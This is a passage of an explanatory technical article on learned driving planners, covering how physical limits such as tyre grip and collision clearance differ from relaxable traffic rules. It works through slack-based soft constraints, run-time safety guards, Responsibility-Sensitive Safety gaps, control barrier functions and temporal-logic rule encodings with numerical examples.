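# Fixed physical limits and relaxable traffic rules in learned driving planners

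## What a driving planner must respect, and what it may set aside

A learned driving planner is a neural network that proposes where a vehicle should go over the next few seconds. It learns from recorded driving, simulation, or both, and works within a larger system that includes sensors, maps, a controller for steering and brakes, and usually some separate safety checks. The planner must respect physical limits, such as the grip of the tyres and the distance the car must keep from people and other vehicles. It must also follow traffic rules, but human drivers sometimes break these for good reason, for example by crossing a solid line when that is the only way past a stopped van. Many safety designs therefore enforce the physical limits for the whole drive and relax the traffic rules under certain conditions. Published designs differ on which requirements belong in each group, partly because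 engineers use the word "constraint" for several different things.

### From sensor data to a trajectory

The inputs vary by system. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists camera images, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data, the vehicle's own state, detailed maps, route commands and, in some recent systems, instructions in ordinary language. The output is either a control command, which sets the immediate amount of steering, throttle or brake, or a trajectory, which is a planned sequence of positions, headings and speeds that a separate controller follows.

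Most learned planners learn by imitation. The network receives a recorded situation $o_i$ together with the trajectory $\tau_i$ that an expert drove in it, and training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to shrink an average error such as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \tau_\theta(o_i)-\tau_i\rVert^2 .$$

A limit, such as a metre of clearance from pedestrians, requires that $g(\tau_\theta(o))\le 0$ in every situation $o$ the car will ever meet, where $g$ is the shortfall in clearance. A small average error does not guarantee this, because it does not bound the worst case. Half a metre of error adds the same amount to the sum on an empty road as it does beside a cyclist, and a situation that occurs once in a hundred thousand examples barely changes the sum.

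Tests can share this weakness. Guan and colleagues object to scoring planners by their distance from a recorded human drive, because such scores often fail to reflect collisions, rule-breaking and the ability to recover from a mistake. Recovery matters because a planner that drifts off the expert's path reaches situations that are rare in its training data, and its errors compound.

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports results for TransFuser v6 (TFv6), a strong agent that combines camera, lidar and radar and predicts both a path and a target speed. TFv6 was tested on Fail2Drive, a simulator benchmark of 200 short routes with rare hazards. The routes come in pairs that share a road and a hazard, but one route in each pair has unfamiliar objects or arrangements. TFv6 completed 93.3% of the familiar routes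 cleanly and 70.7% of the unfamiliar ones. Its driving score on the unfamiliar routes, which measures progress with deductions for infractions, was still 79.5 out of 100. Yet it hit a pedestrian on 6.3% of routes and fixed scenery on 15.0%. The benchmark stages hazards on purpose, so these rates do not carry over to ordinary roads, but they show that a planner with a decent average score can still have many serious collisions.

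### A blocked lane

Suppose a car with such a planner is driving on a two-lane road, one lane in each direction, with a solid line between them. A van has stopped in the car's lane and leaves too little width to squeeze past without crossing the line. Another car is coming the other way. The planner might propose any of these trajectories:

- **Plan A.** The car stops behind the van and waits there until the van moves.
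- **Plan B.** The car crosses the solid line at once and passes the oncoming car with too little room between them.
- **Plan C.** The car waits behind the van, lets the oncoming car go by, then crosses the line slowly, passes the van and returns to its lane.

The brakes, tyres and steering can carry out all three plans. Plan A stays in the lane, which may mean waiting for hours if the van's driver has left for the day. Plans B and C both cross the line, but at different moments and with very different gaps to the oncoming car. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026), a study from the truck-automation company TORC Robotics, counts crossing a lane boundary to pass a stopped obstacle among the routine conflicts of driving.

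### Feasibility limits, collision limits and semantic rules

Papers on planning may use the word "constraint" for tyre grip, the gap to an oncoming car and a solid line on the road, but these affect a plan differently when it conflicts with them.

Tyre grip is a *feasibility limit*, a bound set by the vehicle and the road that the car cannot exceed, whatever the plan. If a planned trajectory needs more grip than the road offers, the car follows a wider one. In an example from Lee's (2026) lecture notes, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a cart rolls towards a wall at 1 m/s and can brake at no more than 2 m/s², so it needs 0.25 m to stop. If the cart is only 0.15 m from the safety margin in front of the wall, no available command can keep it out of that margin, and replanning more often does not help.

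The safety margin itself is a *collision limit*, a required distance or stopping margin to people, vehicles and obstacles. A car can break this limit, so the design has to forbid it. Breaking it does not always cause a crash. Lee's cart may still stop short of the wall if the designer chose a wide enough margin. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) make the same point about cars in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*: keeping every clearance rule at all times guarantees that there is no collision, but a car can break a rule without colliding. In Plan B the two cars may well miss each other, but the plan has used up the room they would need if one swerved or reacted late.

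A *semantic rule* depends on what things mean. For example, a car can physically drive over a solid line, but the law restricts crossing it. *LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples yielding to emergency vehicles, obeying a traffic officer's gestures and stopping for a school bus, and argues that methods that work well for preventing collisions cannot express such duties. The wording of the rules is part of the difficulty. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022), an account of work at the British company Five AI, cites Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, which tells drivers to return to the left soon after overtaking but not to cut in. People interpret this from context, but a program needs a distance or time, which the rule doesn't give. Driving codes also contain exceptions and conflicting rules,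 so there can be a good reason to break a semantic rule, but there is never one to plan a manoeuvre that needs more grip than the tyres have.

Traffic rules and physical limits do mix in practice. In *Ensuring Safe Physical AI in Urban Mobility via Hazard-Informed Synthesized Envelopes*, Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026) describe how a driving system represents one pedestrian in three layers. The pedestrian is a road user with a right of way in the symbolic layer, an obstacle with a predicted path in the spatial layer, and a moving object with a position and a velocity in the dynamic layer. Through these layers, "yield to the pedestrian" becomes a sideways gap of at least 0.5 m and a stop before the crossing if the pedestrian is within two seconds of arriving. In the code, that gap looks exactly like a collision limit, so a designer who later wants to relax the rule has to remember where the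 number came from. Odinokov and Yavorskiy call a state safe only if it satisfies all three layers at once, a definition that, read literally, excludes Plan C.

### Hard constraints, soft constraints and slack

Many planning systems hand their requirements to an optimiser, a program that searches for the trajectory with the lowest cost. With a learned planner, the optimiser may come in during training or afterwards, as a second stage that corrects the network's output. A *hard constraint* is a condition that every accepted plan must meet, whatever the cost in other aims. If $g(x)$ is the amount by which a plan $x$ breaks the condition, the hard version is simply $g(x)\le 0$. A *soft constraint* is a condition that a plan may break at a price. The usual device is a *slack* variable $s$, which measures the size of the breach:

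$$g(x)\le s,\qquad s\ge 0,\qquad \text{total cost}=J(x)+\rho s^2 .$$

Here $J$ covers everything else the designer cares about, such as progress and comfort, and the weight $\rho$ scales the penalty on slack. A plan that strays 0.8 m over the solid line needs a slack of at least 0.8 and incurs a penalty of $0.64\rho$. Whether the optimiser picks that plan depends on how much it lowers $J$. Hajieghrary and colleagues use this squared form because their solver handles it better, but they acknowledge that it shrinks the penalty for small breaches almost to nothing, even for the rules with the largest weights.

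The drawback of hard constraints is that the problem has no solution if they conflict. *PlaCo* (2025), a framework for robot planning, makes this need for consistency explicit. Suppose the designer of the car behind the van makes three conditions hard: stay on the near side of the line, keep clear of the van, and keep moving at some minimum speed. Soon no trajectory meets all three, and the optimiser returns no plan. The car then needs a *fallback*, a plan that takes over when no acceptable one is available.

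### Where designers draw the hard line

Some designs keep very few constraints hard because of the risk that no solution will satisfy them all. The controller of Hajieghrary and colleagues at TORC has hard bounds only on acceleration, steering and the vehicle's speed range. Collision avoidance and the road edge are soft constraints in the top tier of four tiers of penalty weights, and traffic lights and the legal speed limit are in the second. The team acknowledges that a large enough gain in a lower tier can outweigh a violation in a higher one, and that compliance with the safety rules was slightly under 100% in their 150 simulated scenarios. Xiao and colleagues also make only the vehicle's own limits hard. They relax everything else, including clearance, starting with the least important rules. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) adds slack to the collision constraints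 specifically to guarantee that a solution exists.

Allowing slack in the collision limit helps when no trajectory keeps the full clearance, such as when a child runs into the road. A strict optimiser then returns no plan, but an optimiser with slack can still return one that keeps most of the clearance. The drawback is that the collision limit becomes a very heavily weighted preference.

Others accept the risk and make collision avoidance a hard constraint. Hawasly and colleagues set hard constraints on the vehicle's kinematic limits and on collisions with other road users and the road boundary, and leave progress and smoothness soft. *Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications* (2025) also has a hard collision constraint, with a minimum distance that grows with speed. *DiffSlack* (2026), a learned path planner for cluttered spaces, imposes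 160 hard inequalities on a 40-point path, 120 for collisions and 40 for turning radius. In *DRIVE* (2025), maximum speed, maximum acceleration and a minimum distance to the vehicle in front are hard constraints, and habits inferred from human driving are soft.

Some designs also treat traffic rules as hard constraints. The safety layer that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues add to TFv6 limits the command for red lights and the speed limit just as it does for obstacles, pedestrians and steering stability, and it applies the strictest bound when they disagree. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes a similar shield, which blocks actions that would break a stop-on-red rule, a clearance requirement, a minimum time to collision or a speed cap. An engineer can easily audit such a list, but it doesn't allow for an officer waving traffic through a red light, one of the cases Cheng and colleagues have in mind.

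A planner can even reverse this order by relaxing physical limits. *Sliding Mode Control for Safe Trajectory Tracking with Moving Obstacles Avoidance* (2026) puts slack on the speed and steering bounds, so the optimiser may plan more steering than the wheels can deliver. The real wheels stop at their limit, and the car's motion then differs from the motion the optimiser checked. Readers therefore learn very little from the phrase "hard safety constraints" until they see which constraints it covers.

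### Hard in the mathematics, fixed in the architecture

A plan that breaks a hard constraint is not a valid solution to the optimisation problem, but the vehicle may still break that constraint on the road. Other software in the vehicle may change the limit's value before the optimiser starts, remove the constraint, or bypass the optimiser altogether. A limit is *non-overridable* when no other part of the system can change or skip it while the vehicle is driving. Whether a limit is non-overridable depends on which component in the architecture determines the final command and which components can write to the limit's settings.

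An *override* is a decision to let a plan break a semantic rule in a given situation. The solid line can be a hard constraint and still be open to override if a supervising module can remove it from the list of constraints once the lane is blocked. Removing it makes Plan C available. Conversely, the clearance to the oncoming car can be a soft constraint whose weight nothing in the vehicle can change, and the optimiser may still trade that clearance away.

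A planner can violate a hard constraint because its optimiser runs out of time. Hawasly and colleagues describe PILOT, in which a network imitates a slow optimiser and a faster optimiser corrects the network's output while the car drives. They acknowledge that PILOT cannot guarantee every specification at all times, because the faster optimiser may not converge in the time allowed. Hajieghrary and colleagues stop their solver after 90 milliseconds and pass the best answer so far through a model of the vehicle before execution. They call the result a prototype and do not claim formal safety. Lee warns that even a plan that meets every constraint within its few seconds may end in a state from which no safe continuation exists.

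Odinokov and Yavorskiy borrow three architectural requirements from earlier work on robot software. *Projection* moves a learned model's command into an allowed region. *Isolation* reserves computing time for the safety functions, so that a neural network cannot use up the time they need. *Transfer* hands control to a verified fallback. Isolation is the easiest to overlook, but a safety check that misses its time slot has in effect been skipped. They are still building a proof of concept, so the scheme has no test results yet.

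A *run-time guard*, a separate component that checks the planner's output before execution and corrects or replaces it, comes nearer to a non-overridable limit. One example, the safety layer of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues, sits at the last interface before the vehicle, does not change the network, and can only narrow the set of allowed commands. When the planner steered into the oncoming lane in one of their test cases, no allowed command remained and the guard stopped the car. The guard could not have turned a Plan B into a Plan C, because it can block an unsafe command but cannot supply a manoeuvre that the planner never proposed. The learned planner also has some influence over the guard that should restrain it. The guard treats an obstacle as a threat only if the obstacle lies in a corridor around the network's planned path, and when that path swings steadily to one side, the corridor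 narrows so that the guard does not block an evasive manoeuvre.

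## Physical limits as formulas

The firmest limits on a trajectory come from the car's steering, engine and brakes. Tyre grip limits it just as firmly, but this limit changes with the road surface. The distance a car must keep from other road users is less firm, because it depends on assumptions about how they will behave. Engineers write all these limits as equations and inequalities that a computer can check many times a second.

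### The bicycle model and the actuators

A planner can describe a car's motion with the *kinematic bicycle model*, which treats the two front wheels as a single wheel and does the same at the rear. Polack, Altché and colleagues (2018), in *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture*, write it as

$$\dot X=V\cos(\psi+\beta),\quad \dot Y=V\sin(\psi+\beta),\quad \dot\psi=\frac{V}{l_r}\sin\beta,\quad \dot V=a,\quad \dot\delta=\omega,$$

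$$\beta=\arctan\!\left(\frac{l_r}{l_f+l_r}\tan\delta\right).$$

A dot stands for a rate of change. The car has position $(X,Y)$, heading $\psi$, speed $V$ and front-wheel angle $\delta$. The lengths $l_f$ and $l_r$ run from the centre of gravity to the front and rear axles, and $\beta$ is the angle between the car's heading and the direction in which its centre of gravity travels. The planner sets only the acceleration $a$ and the steering rate $\omega$, and the equations determine the rest. In this model a car cannot slide sideways, and it can turn only while it is rolling. If a neural network outputs only a list of positions, the list may violate these equations, and then no combination of steering and pedals can make the car follow it.

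The actuators add bounds on $a$ and $\omega$. Polack and colleagues' planner allows accelerations from −8 to +6 m/s² and steering rates up to 0.5 radians per second in either direction. At that rate the front wheels need about half a second to turn by 15 degrees, so the car cannot swerve instantly even on a perfect road.

The model also assumes that the wheels roll without slipping. The same group compared it with a much more detailed simulation of a car in steady curves and concluded that it holds only while sideways acceleration stays below half of what the tyres can supply. Their planner updates the trajectory ten times a second, and a separate controller follows it at a hundred times a second. If the planner exceeds the acceleration limit, the car leaves the planned path, and the controller can't steer around obstacles because it has no information about them. Even so, Polack and colleagues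 make both the acceleration limit and their obstacle constraints soft.

### Tyre grip

The friction coefficient $\mu$ is the ratio between the largest horizontal force the tyres can exert and the weight they carry. On a flat road, the car's acceleration in any direction therefore cannot exceed $\mu g$, where $g$ is 9.81 m/s². A car that brakes at this limit from speed $V$ needs a distance of

$$d=\frac{V^2}{2\mu g}.$$

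From 15 m/s (54 km/h), the braking distance is about 14 m at a friction coefficient of 0.8, typical of dry asphalt, and about 38 m at 0.3, which is closer to packed snow. Each half second of reaction time adds 7.5 m.

Braking and cornering draw on the same grip. If $a_x$ is the acceleration along the car and $a_y$ the acceleration across it, then

$$a_x^2+a_y^2\le(\mu g)^2 .$$

A car at 15 m/s on a curve of 100 m radius needs 2.25 m/s² of sideways acceleration to stay in its lane. On the dry road this leaves 7.5 m/s² for braking, almost the full amount. At a friction of 0.3 the tyres can supply only 2.9 m/s² in total, which leaves 1.9 m/s² when braking begins. A planner that checks braking and steering separately would approve a plan that uses 2.5 m/s² of each, and the car would slide.

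The grip limit is physical, but the planner works with an estimate of the friction coefficient $\mu$. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), a test programme for self-driving cars, assumes a dry-road value of about 0.72 and therefore treats any situation that requires braking harder than 7.06 m/s² as infeasible. Kobayashi, Weber and Gerdes (2024) point out in *Trajectory Planning Using Tire Thermodynamics for Automated Drifting* that friction varies with tyre temperature as well as road surface, although planners have usually treated it as a constant.

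A car can lose control even when its planner obeys a physical limit, if that limit is based on a wrong estimate. *GripMap* (2025) analyses a spin by an autonomous racing car from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) as it overtook on a banked turn. The planner had stayed within its bounds but had overestimated the grip away from the usual racing line. When the researchers lowered the grip there in a detailed simulation, the simulated car spun too. With a map of the local grip, the planner entered the corner more slowly and chose a line lower on the banking, where the tyres kept their grip.

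Ordinary cars have no such map. Estimators that work from wheel slip measure the surface already under the wheels, which is too late to slow down for a snowy bend. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a camera and a vision-language model, a neural network that interprets images and outputs text. Every two seconds the model labels the road surface as dry, wet or snowy, and a fixed mapping converts the label into a value of $\mu$. A controller running at 20 steps a second then has to stay within limits computed from that value. In a driving simulator, the system completed every trial and outperformed a conventional controller.

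This design lets a neural network set a physical limit, so the limit can now be overridden. If the network mistakes a snowy road for a wet one, the controller will enforce the wrong limit without fail, and the list of labels doesn't include ice. Yang, Li and colleagues accept this risk because a fixed value would be either unsafe on ice or so low that the car drives very slowly on dry asphalt.

### The following distance of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

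A collision limit needs a number for how much room is enough. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for this developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye. The paper starts from the observation that no car can guarantee its own safety. A car boxed in on a motorway cannot escape if its neighbours steer into it, and the only way to rule this out is to stay parked. RSS therefore aims for a car that never *causes* a crash, provided that others behave within stated bounds.

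For two cars in one lane, the formula assumes the worst behaviour within those bounds. The front car brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car accelerates for its whole response time, then brakes at a rate set in advance, and must still stop in time. Suppose both cars start at 15 m/s. The rear car has a response time $t$ of 0.5 s, accelerates at $a=2$ m/s² and brakes at $b_r=4$ m/s², while the front car brakes at $b_f=8$ m/s².

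- During the response time the rear car covers $v_r t=7.5$ m at its present speed.
- Its acceleration adds $\tfrac12 at^2=0.25$ m and brings it to 16 m/s.
- Braking to a stop from 16 m/s takes $(v_r+at)^2/(2b_r)=32$ m.
- The front car rolls on for $v_f^2/(2b_f)\approx 14.1$ m before it stops, which reduces the gap the rear car needs.

The required gap is therefore

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_rt+\tfrac12at^2+\frac{(v_r+at)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right]_+\approx 25.7\text{ m},$$

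where the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. It is enough to compare the stopping points because, as long as the rear car brakes more gently than the front one, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both have stopped. A computer-checked proof of the same-lane rule, in *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), confirms that no collision follows within the model.

The gap depends heavily on the assumed values. The table keeps both speeds at 15 m/s and the acceleration at 2 m/s².

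| Response time | Rear car's braking | Front car's braking | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 25.7 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 15.0 m |
| 0.3 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 20.9 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 28.5 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | instant stop | 39.8 m |

A following distance of 20 m would break the limit in the first row but satisfy it in the second, under the same road conditions. To follow safely at the smaller gap, the car must actually brake at 6 m/s² when needed. *Behavioral Safety Assessment* classes braking that hard behind a leading vehicle as high risk and braking at 4 m/s² as medium risk. Harder braking also gives the driver behind less time to react. The last row shows the opposite extreme, in which the car treats everything ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption because traffic could not flow, and they want regulators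 to set the values.

RSS also specifies what to do when the gap becomes too small. During the response time, the rear car may drive freely as long as it does not exceed the assumed acceleration. It must then brake at $b_r$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, calls the formula and this "proper response" two halves of one rule, because the proof covers only a response that begins while the gap is still safe. When several cars are nearby, the vehicle calculates an acceleration limit for each and obeys the strictest.

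When two cars meet head-on, as they could if the car behind the stopped van crosses the solid line, both have to stop within the gap. Under RSS, the car on the wrong side has to brake harder. If both cars are travelling at 15 m/s with the same response time and acceleration, and the overtaking car brakes at 6 m/s² and the oncoming one at 4 m/s², their stopping distances add up to about 69 m. The gap closes at 30 m/s, so the overtaking car needs far more than 69 m when it pulls out.

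### Who chooses the assumed values

The standard IEEE 2846 addresses such choices by setting out what safety models for automated driving must assume about other road users. An overview that IEEE (2022) presented shortly before final approval defines behaviour as "reasonably foreseeable" if it is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. When one car follows another, the model assumes that the leader brakes no harder than some maximum $\beta_{\max}$. The overview gives no value for $\beta_{\max}$, but it cites a German rule that lets an automated car assume the vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s², the value in the fourth row of the table.

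IEEE 2846 therefore specifies which assumptions a designer must make explicit but does not set their values. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard leaves this to regulators or manufacturers. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, offers methods for finding the values.

*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes one such method, which estimates how often each kind of situation occurs per hour of driving, then looks for the range of values that a car will go outside only at some small chosen rate. If the range is for braking by the car in front, its upper end could serve as $b_f$. The method replaces a vague phrase with a measurable one, but someone still has to decide which rate is small enough.

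Without these numbers, any guarantee about traffic as a whole is weaker. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there would be no accidents if every road user kept to the assumptions and responded properly. This requires compatible values, because a car that can brake at 9 m/s² endangers a car behind it that assumes a maximum of 8 m/s². According to *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026), IEEE 2846 does not prescribe a conformity test or the automated car's own behaviour. It also does not guarantee that two conforming vehicles are safe around each other. According to IEEE's working-group page, the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction.

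The RSS proof also assumes accurate perception. The formula uses the true positions and speeds, but Hasuo warns that the car has only measured values, which come partly from neural networks. If the front car is travelling at 14 m/s and the sensors report 15 m/s, the required gap in the first row is 1.8 m too short. If the sensors miss the front car, the formula is never applied to it.

### Control barrier functions

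RSS gives a distance and an emergency response. A *control barrier function* limits the command at every moment, so that the car begins to yield before it reaches the edge of what is safe. The designer chooses a function $h(x)$ of the car's state $x$ that is positive when there is room to spare and zero at the limit. The states with $h(x)\ge 0$ form the *safe set*. Every command must then satisfy

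$$\dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\,h(x),$$

where $u$ is the command, here the acceleration, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but only at a rate in proportion to what remains of it. At the edge, where $h=0$, it may not shrink at all, so a car that starts in the safe set stays there.

Suppose the car must keep at least 1.5 seconds of travel behind the one in front. With a gap $D$, its own speed $v$ and the front car's speed $v_f$, the barrier is $h=D-1.5v$. The gap changes at the rate $v_f-v$, so the condition becomes

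$$u\le\frac{v_f-v+\alpha(D-1.5v)}{1.5}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ per second, a car travelling at 15 m/s, 30 m behind one travelling at 13 m/s, can accelerate at up to 1.2 m/s². At 25 m, it must brake at 0.5 m/s² or more, even though the gap is still 2.5 m above the minimum. A larger $\alpha$ would let it brake later, but it would then have to brake harder.

The car also has a speed it would like to reach, and the barrier must take precedence over it. A standard way to arrange this is a *quadratic program*, an optimisation problem with a squared cost and linear constraints that a computer can solve afresh at each control step. Let $v^*$ be the target speed and $s$ a slack:

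$$\min_{u,\,s}\;u^2+\rho s^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha h(x),\qquad 2(v-v^*)\,u\le-\lambda(v-v^*)^2+s,$$

together with the actuator bounds on $u$. The second constraint requires the squared speed error to shrink at a rate set by $\lambda$. The slack can relax this demand, but it does not appear in the barrier constraint.

If the target is 17 m/s and $\lambda=1$ per second, the speed constraint requires an acceleration of 1 m/s². With the gap of 25 m, the barrier requires braking at 0.5 m/s². The program brakes at 0.5 m/s² and sets $s=6$, which relaxes the speed constraint enough to allow this. The answer is the same for every positive weight $\rho$, whereas in a single weighted objective a large enough weight on speed could have overridden the barrier. The guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues attached to TFv6 solves a similar small program, which picks the allowed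 command nearest to the network's proposal.

The guarantee depends on measuring $h$ correctly, on brakes and tyres that can deliver the required $u$, and on how the designer accounts for the front car's braking. The barrier $h=D-1.5v$ contains no assumption about how suddenly the front car may brake, so it can require more deceleration than the road allows. A designer can avoid this by subtracting the RSS distance from the gap instead of $1.5v$, but calculating that distance requires an assumption about the front car's braking.

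### Accepting a plan only if a stop remains

*Fail-safe planning* rules out the dead ends Lee warned of by giving every plan a verified way to stop. The car checks its plan and the stop against the *reachable set* of each other road user, which contains every state the road user could be in at a given future time.

A car travelling at 10 m/s that can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² or brake at up to 8 m/s² will travel between 6 and 11 m in one second. In two seconds it will travel between 6.25 m, if it brakes to a stop, and 24 m. The set of positions it could reach therefore grows from 5 m to almost 18 m in length, and it also widens sideways.

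1. The car is driving on an accepted plan that ends in a verified stop.
2. The planner proposes a new plan and adds a stopping manoeuvre that branches off after its first stretch.
3. A checker tests whether the car's path, up to standstill, stays clear of all reachable sets at the corresponding times.
4. If the test succeeds, the car drives the first stretch of the new plan. Otherwise it keeps to the old one, including the stop.

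Every accepted plan contains a stop, so the car has a safe option at the next step as long as the assumptions hold. Control engineers call this *recursive feasibility*. In the blocked lane, the check prevents the car from pulling out when its safety depends on a gap opening later. While the car is beside the van, it needs either a verified stop back in its own lane or enough verified room to finish the pass.

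The method becomes very cautious if the reachable sets contain everything that is physically possible. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes how Althoff and colleagues narrow the sets by excluding behaviour for which the other driver alone would be to blame. The resulting guarantee covers the next one or two seconds and, much as in RSS, is about fault.

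*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that narrows the reachable sets by observing nearby drivers. It records how each driver has accelerated, braked and steered, encloses these actions in an ellipse, and computes the reachable set from that ellipse. If a driver's action falls outside the ellipse, the planner enlarges it. Because a sudden switch to an emergency plan is uncomfortable for passengers, the planner optimises an efficient trajectory and a cautious backup together. It uses barrier constraints to keep the backup out of the reachable sets. In simulations and hardware experiments, the planner made driving more efficient and comfortable without making it less safe.

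However, the ellipse grows only after a driver does something unexpected. A driver who has been gentle for a minute and then brakes hard is outside the predicted set at the moment when the prediction matters most. Yang, Zheng and colleagues note that their method agrees with a worst-case analysis only if the initial data already include the worst actions. They also assume that sensor noise has a known maximum size, which accounts for errors in a detected car's position but not for cars the sensors miss.

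### When no command can meet the limit

Each of these methods works by induction. If the car is in a safe state now, it can reach another safe state a moment later. The induction fails when the car enters a state that the method's assumptions ruled out.

Late detection is one way this happens. Suppose a child steps out from behind the van 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s. With a response time of half a second and dry-road friction of 0.8, the car needs almost 22 m to stop and would reach the child at over 12 m/s. At 10 m/s, it would have stopped just in time. No formula applied after the child appears can make the faster car stop in time, so the planner has to limit its speed earlier by assuming that someone may be hidden behind the van. RSS includes a rule to be careful where visibility is limited, and IEEE 2846 has a scenario for hidden road users. A fail-safe planner slows down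 only if its reachable sets include people hidden from its sensors.

The gap can also become too short when another driver cuts in. If a car cuts in 10 m ahead while both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, the gap is far below the 25.7 m that RSS requires. Under RSS, the automated car must then brake and the driver who cut in is responsible, but the RSS safety proof no longer applies. If that driver then brakes at 8 m/s², the automated car will crash if it brakes at the minimum rate of 4 m/s². Full braking on a dry road would leave about 2 m to spare, provided the automated car had not sped up before braking. RSS also has a general rule that a car must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another, which in this case requires more than the minimum response.

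On ice or snow, a car may not be able to brake at the rate the formula assumes. If the whole road is equally slippery, the front car cannot brake hard either, and a gap of 25.7 m is more than enough. That gap can be too short when the rear car is on a slippery patch and the front car is on a dry surface. With a friction coefficient of 0.3 under the rear car, the required gap grows to about 37 m, so a car following at 25.7 m would be more than 11 m too close.

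A barrier function can also require more braking than the tyres can provide, even while the car is inside its safe set. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s on the slippery surface and detects a vehicle 23 m ahead moving at 5 m/s. The gap is still just over 1.5 seconds, so the car is inside its safe set. But the barrier condition requires braking at 6.5 m/s² and the tyres can provide only 2.9, so the quadratic program has no solution. Full braking would still prevent a crash if the other vehicle kept its speed, since the car would use only about 17 m of the gap in slowing to match it. Dividing constraints into hard and soft does not by itself determine which breach to prefer, so the designer must either specify in advance that the car brakes as hard as it can when the program has no solution, or add a heavily penalised slack to the barrier, which makes the collision limit soft.

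A fail-safe planner that cannot verify a new plan carries out the stopping manoeuvre it last verified. This works well when the optimiser has run out of time or the road ahead has become too crowded, because that manoeuvre is still valid. It works less well on unexpected ice, where the manoeuvre may rely on braking that the tyres can no longer provide.

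## How traffic rules are written so that they can be relaxed

A planner can compute a braking distance from the car's speed and the grip of its tyres, but most traffic rules contain no number, and some conflict. *Minimum-Violation Planning for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from Singapore, where the official handbooks for learner drivers recommend a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle and prohibit crossing a double white line. A driver passing a badly parked vehicle in a narrow lane may have to break one of these rules. To choose between them, a planner has to check whether a trajectory breaks each rule and measure how badly.

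### From a sentence of law to a number

To turn a speed limit of 45 km/h into something a computer can check, an engineer has to decide where the limit applies, what counts as breaking it, and how to compare one breach with another. The first two are easy. The limit applies on a certain stretch of road, and the car breaks it whenever it travels faster than 45 km/h. The comparison leaves more choice. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the approach at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by Aptiv, and give three possible measures:

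- 0 if the car never exceeds the limit, and 1 if it does;
- the time the car spends above the limit;
- that time multiplied by the largest excess over the limit.

Under the first measure, a car that has exceeded the limit once incurs no further penalty for staying above it. The other two can rank the same breaches differently. Ten seconds at 50 km/h score 10 on the time measure and 50 on the combined one, while five seconds at 65 km/h score 5 and 100. A planner using the time measure will therefore overtake quickly to shorten the breach, while one using the combined measure will stay closer to the limit but exceed it for longer.

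Censi and colleagues suggest measuring collisions with people by the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. A planner that cannot avoid a collision will then still brake as hard as it can.

### A red light and a safe gap in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about how things change over time. It belongs to the formal methods that engineers traditionally used to verify computer programs and digital circuits, and that Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal methods to comply with rules*, review for autonomous driving. Its basic operators include $\Box$, "at every step from now on", and $\bigcirc$, "at the next step". With these, a rule for red lights is

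$$\Box\big((\text{red}\wedge\text{before line})\Rightarrow\bigcirc\,\text{before line}\big).$$

At every step, if the light is red and the car is before the stop line, the car must still be before the line at the next step. The rule applies only when both conditions hold, so a car that has already passed the line when the light turns red does not break it and can clear the junction.

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write rules as formulas that consist of "always" followed by conditions on the current step and the next one. They cite earlier work showing that such formulas can express every rule enforced in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars in a mock town. If the car is in a forbidden state, such as being in the wrong lane, they measure the violation by how long it stays there. If the car makes a forbidden change of state, such as running a red light, the violation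 is 1, however long the light has been red.

A safe following distance on a motorway needs a finer measure. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) works with quantities that vary continuously, and it gives each formula a *robustness* value, which is positive if a trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it does not. Let $D$ be the gap to the vehicle ahead and $d_{\min}$ the gap required by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The rule and its robustness are

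$$\varphi=\Box\,(D-d_{\min}\ge 0),\qquad \rho(\varphi)=\min_t\,\big[D(t)-d_{\min}(t)\big],$$

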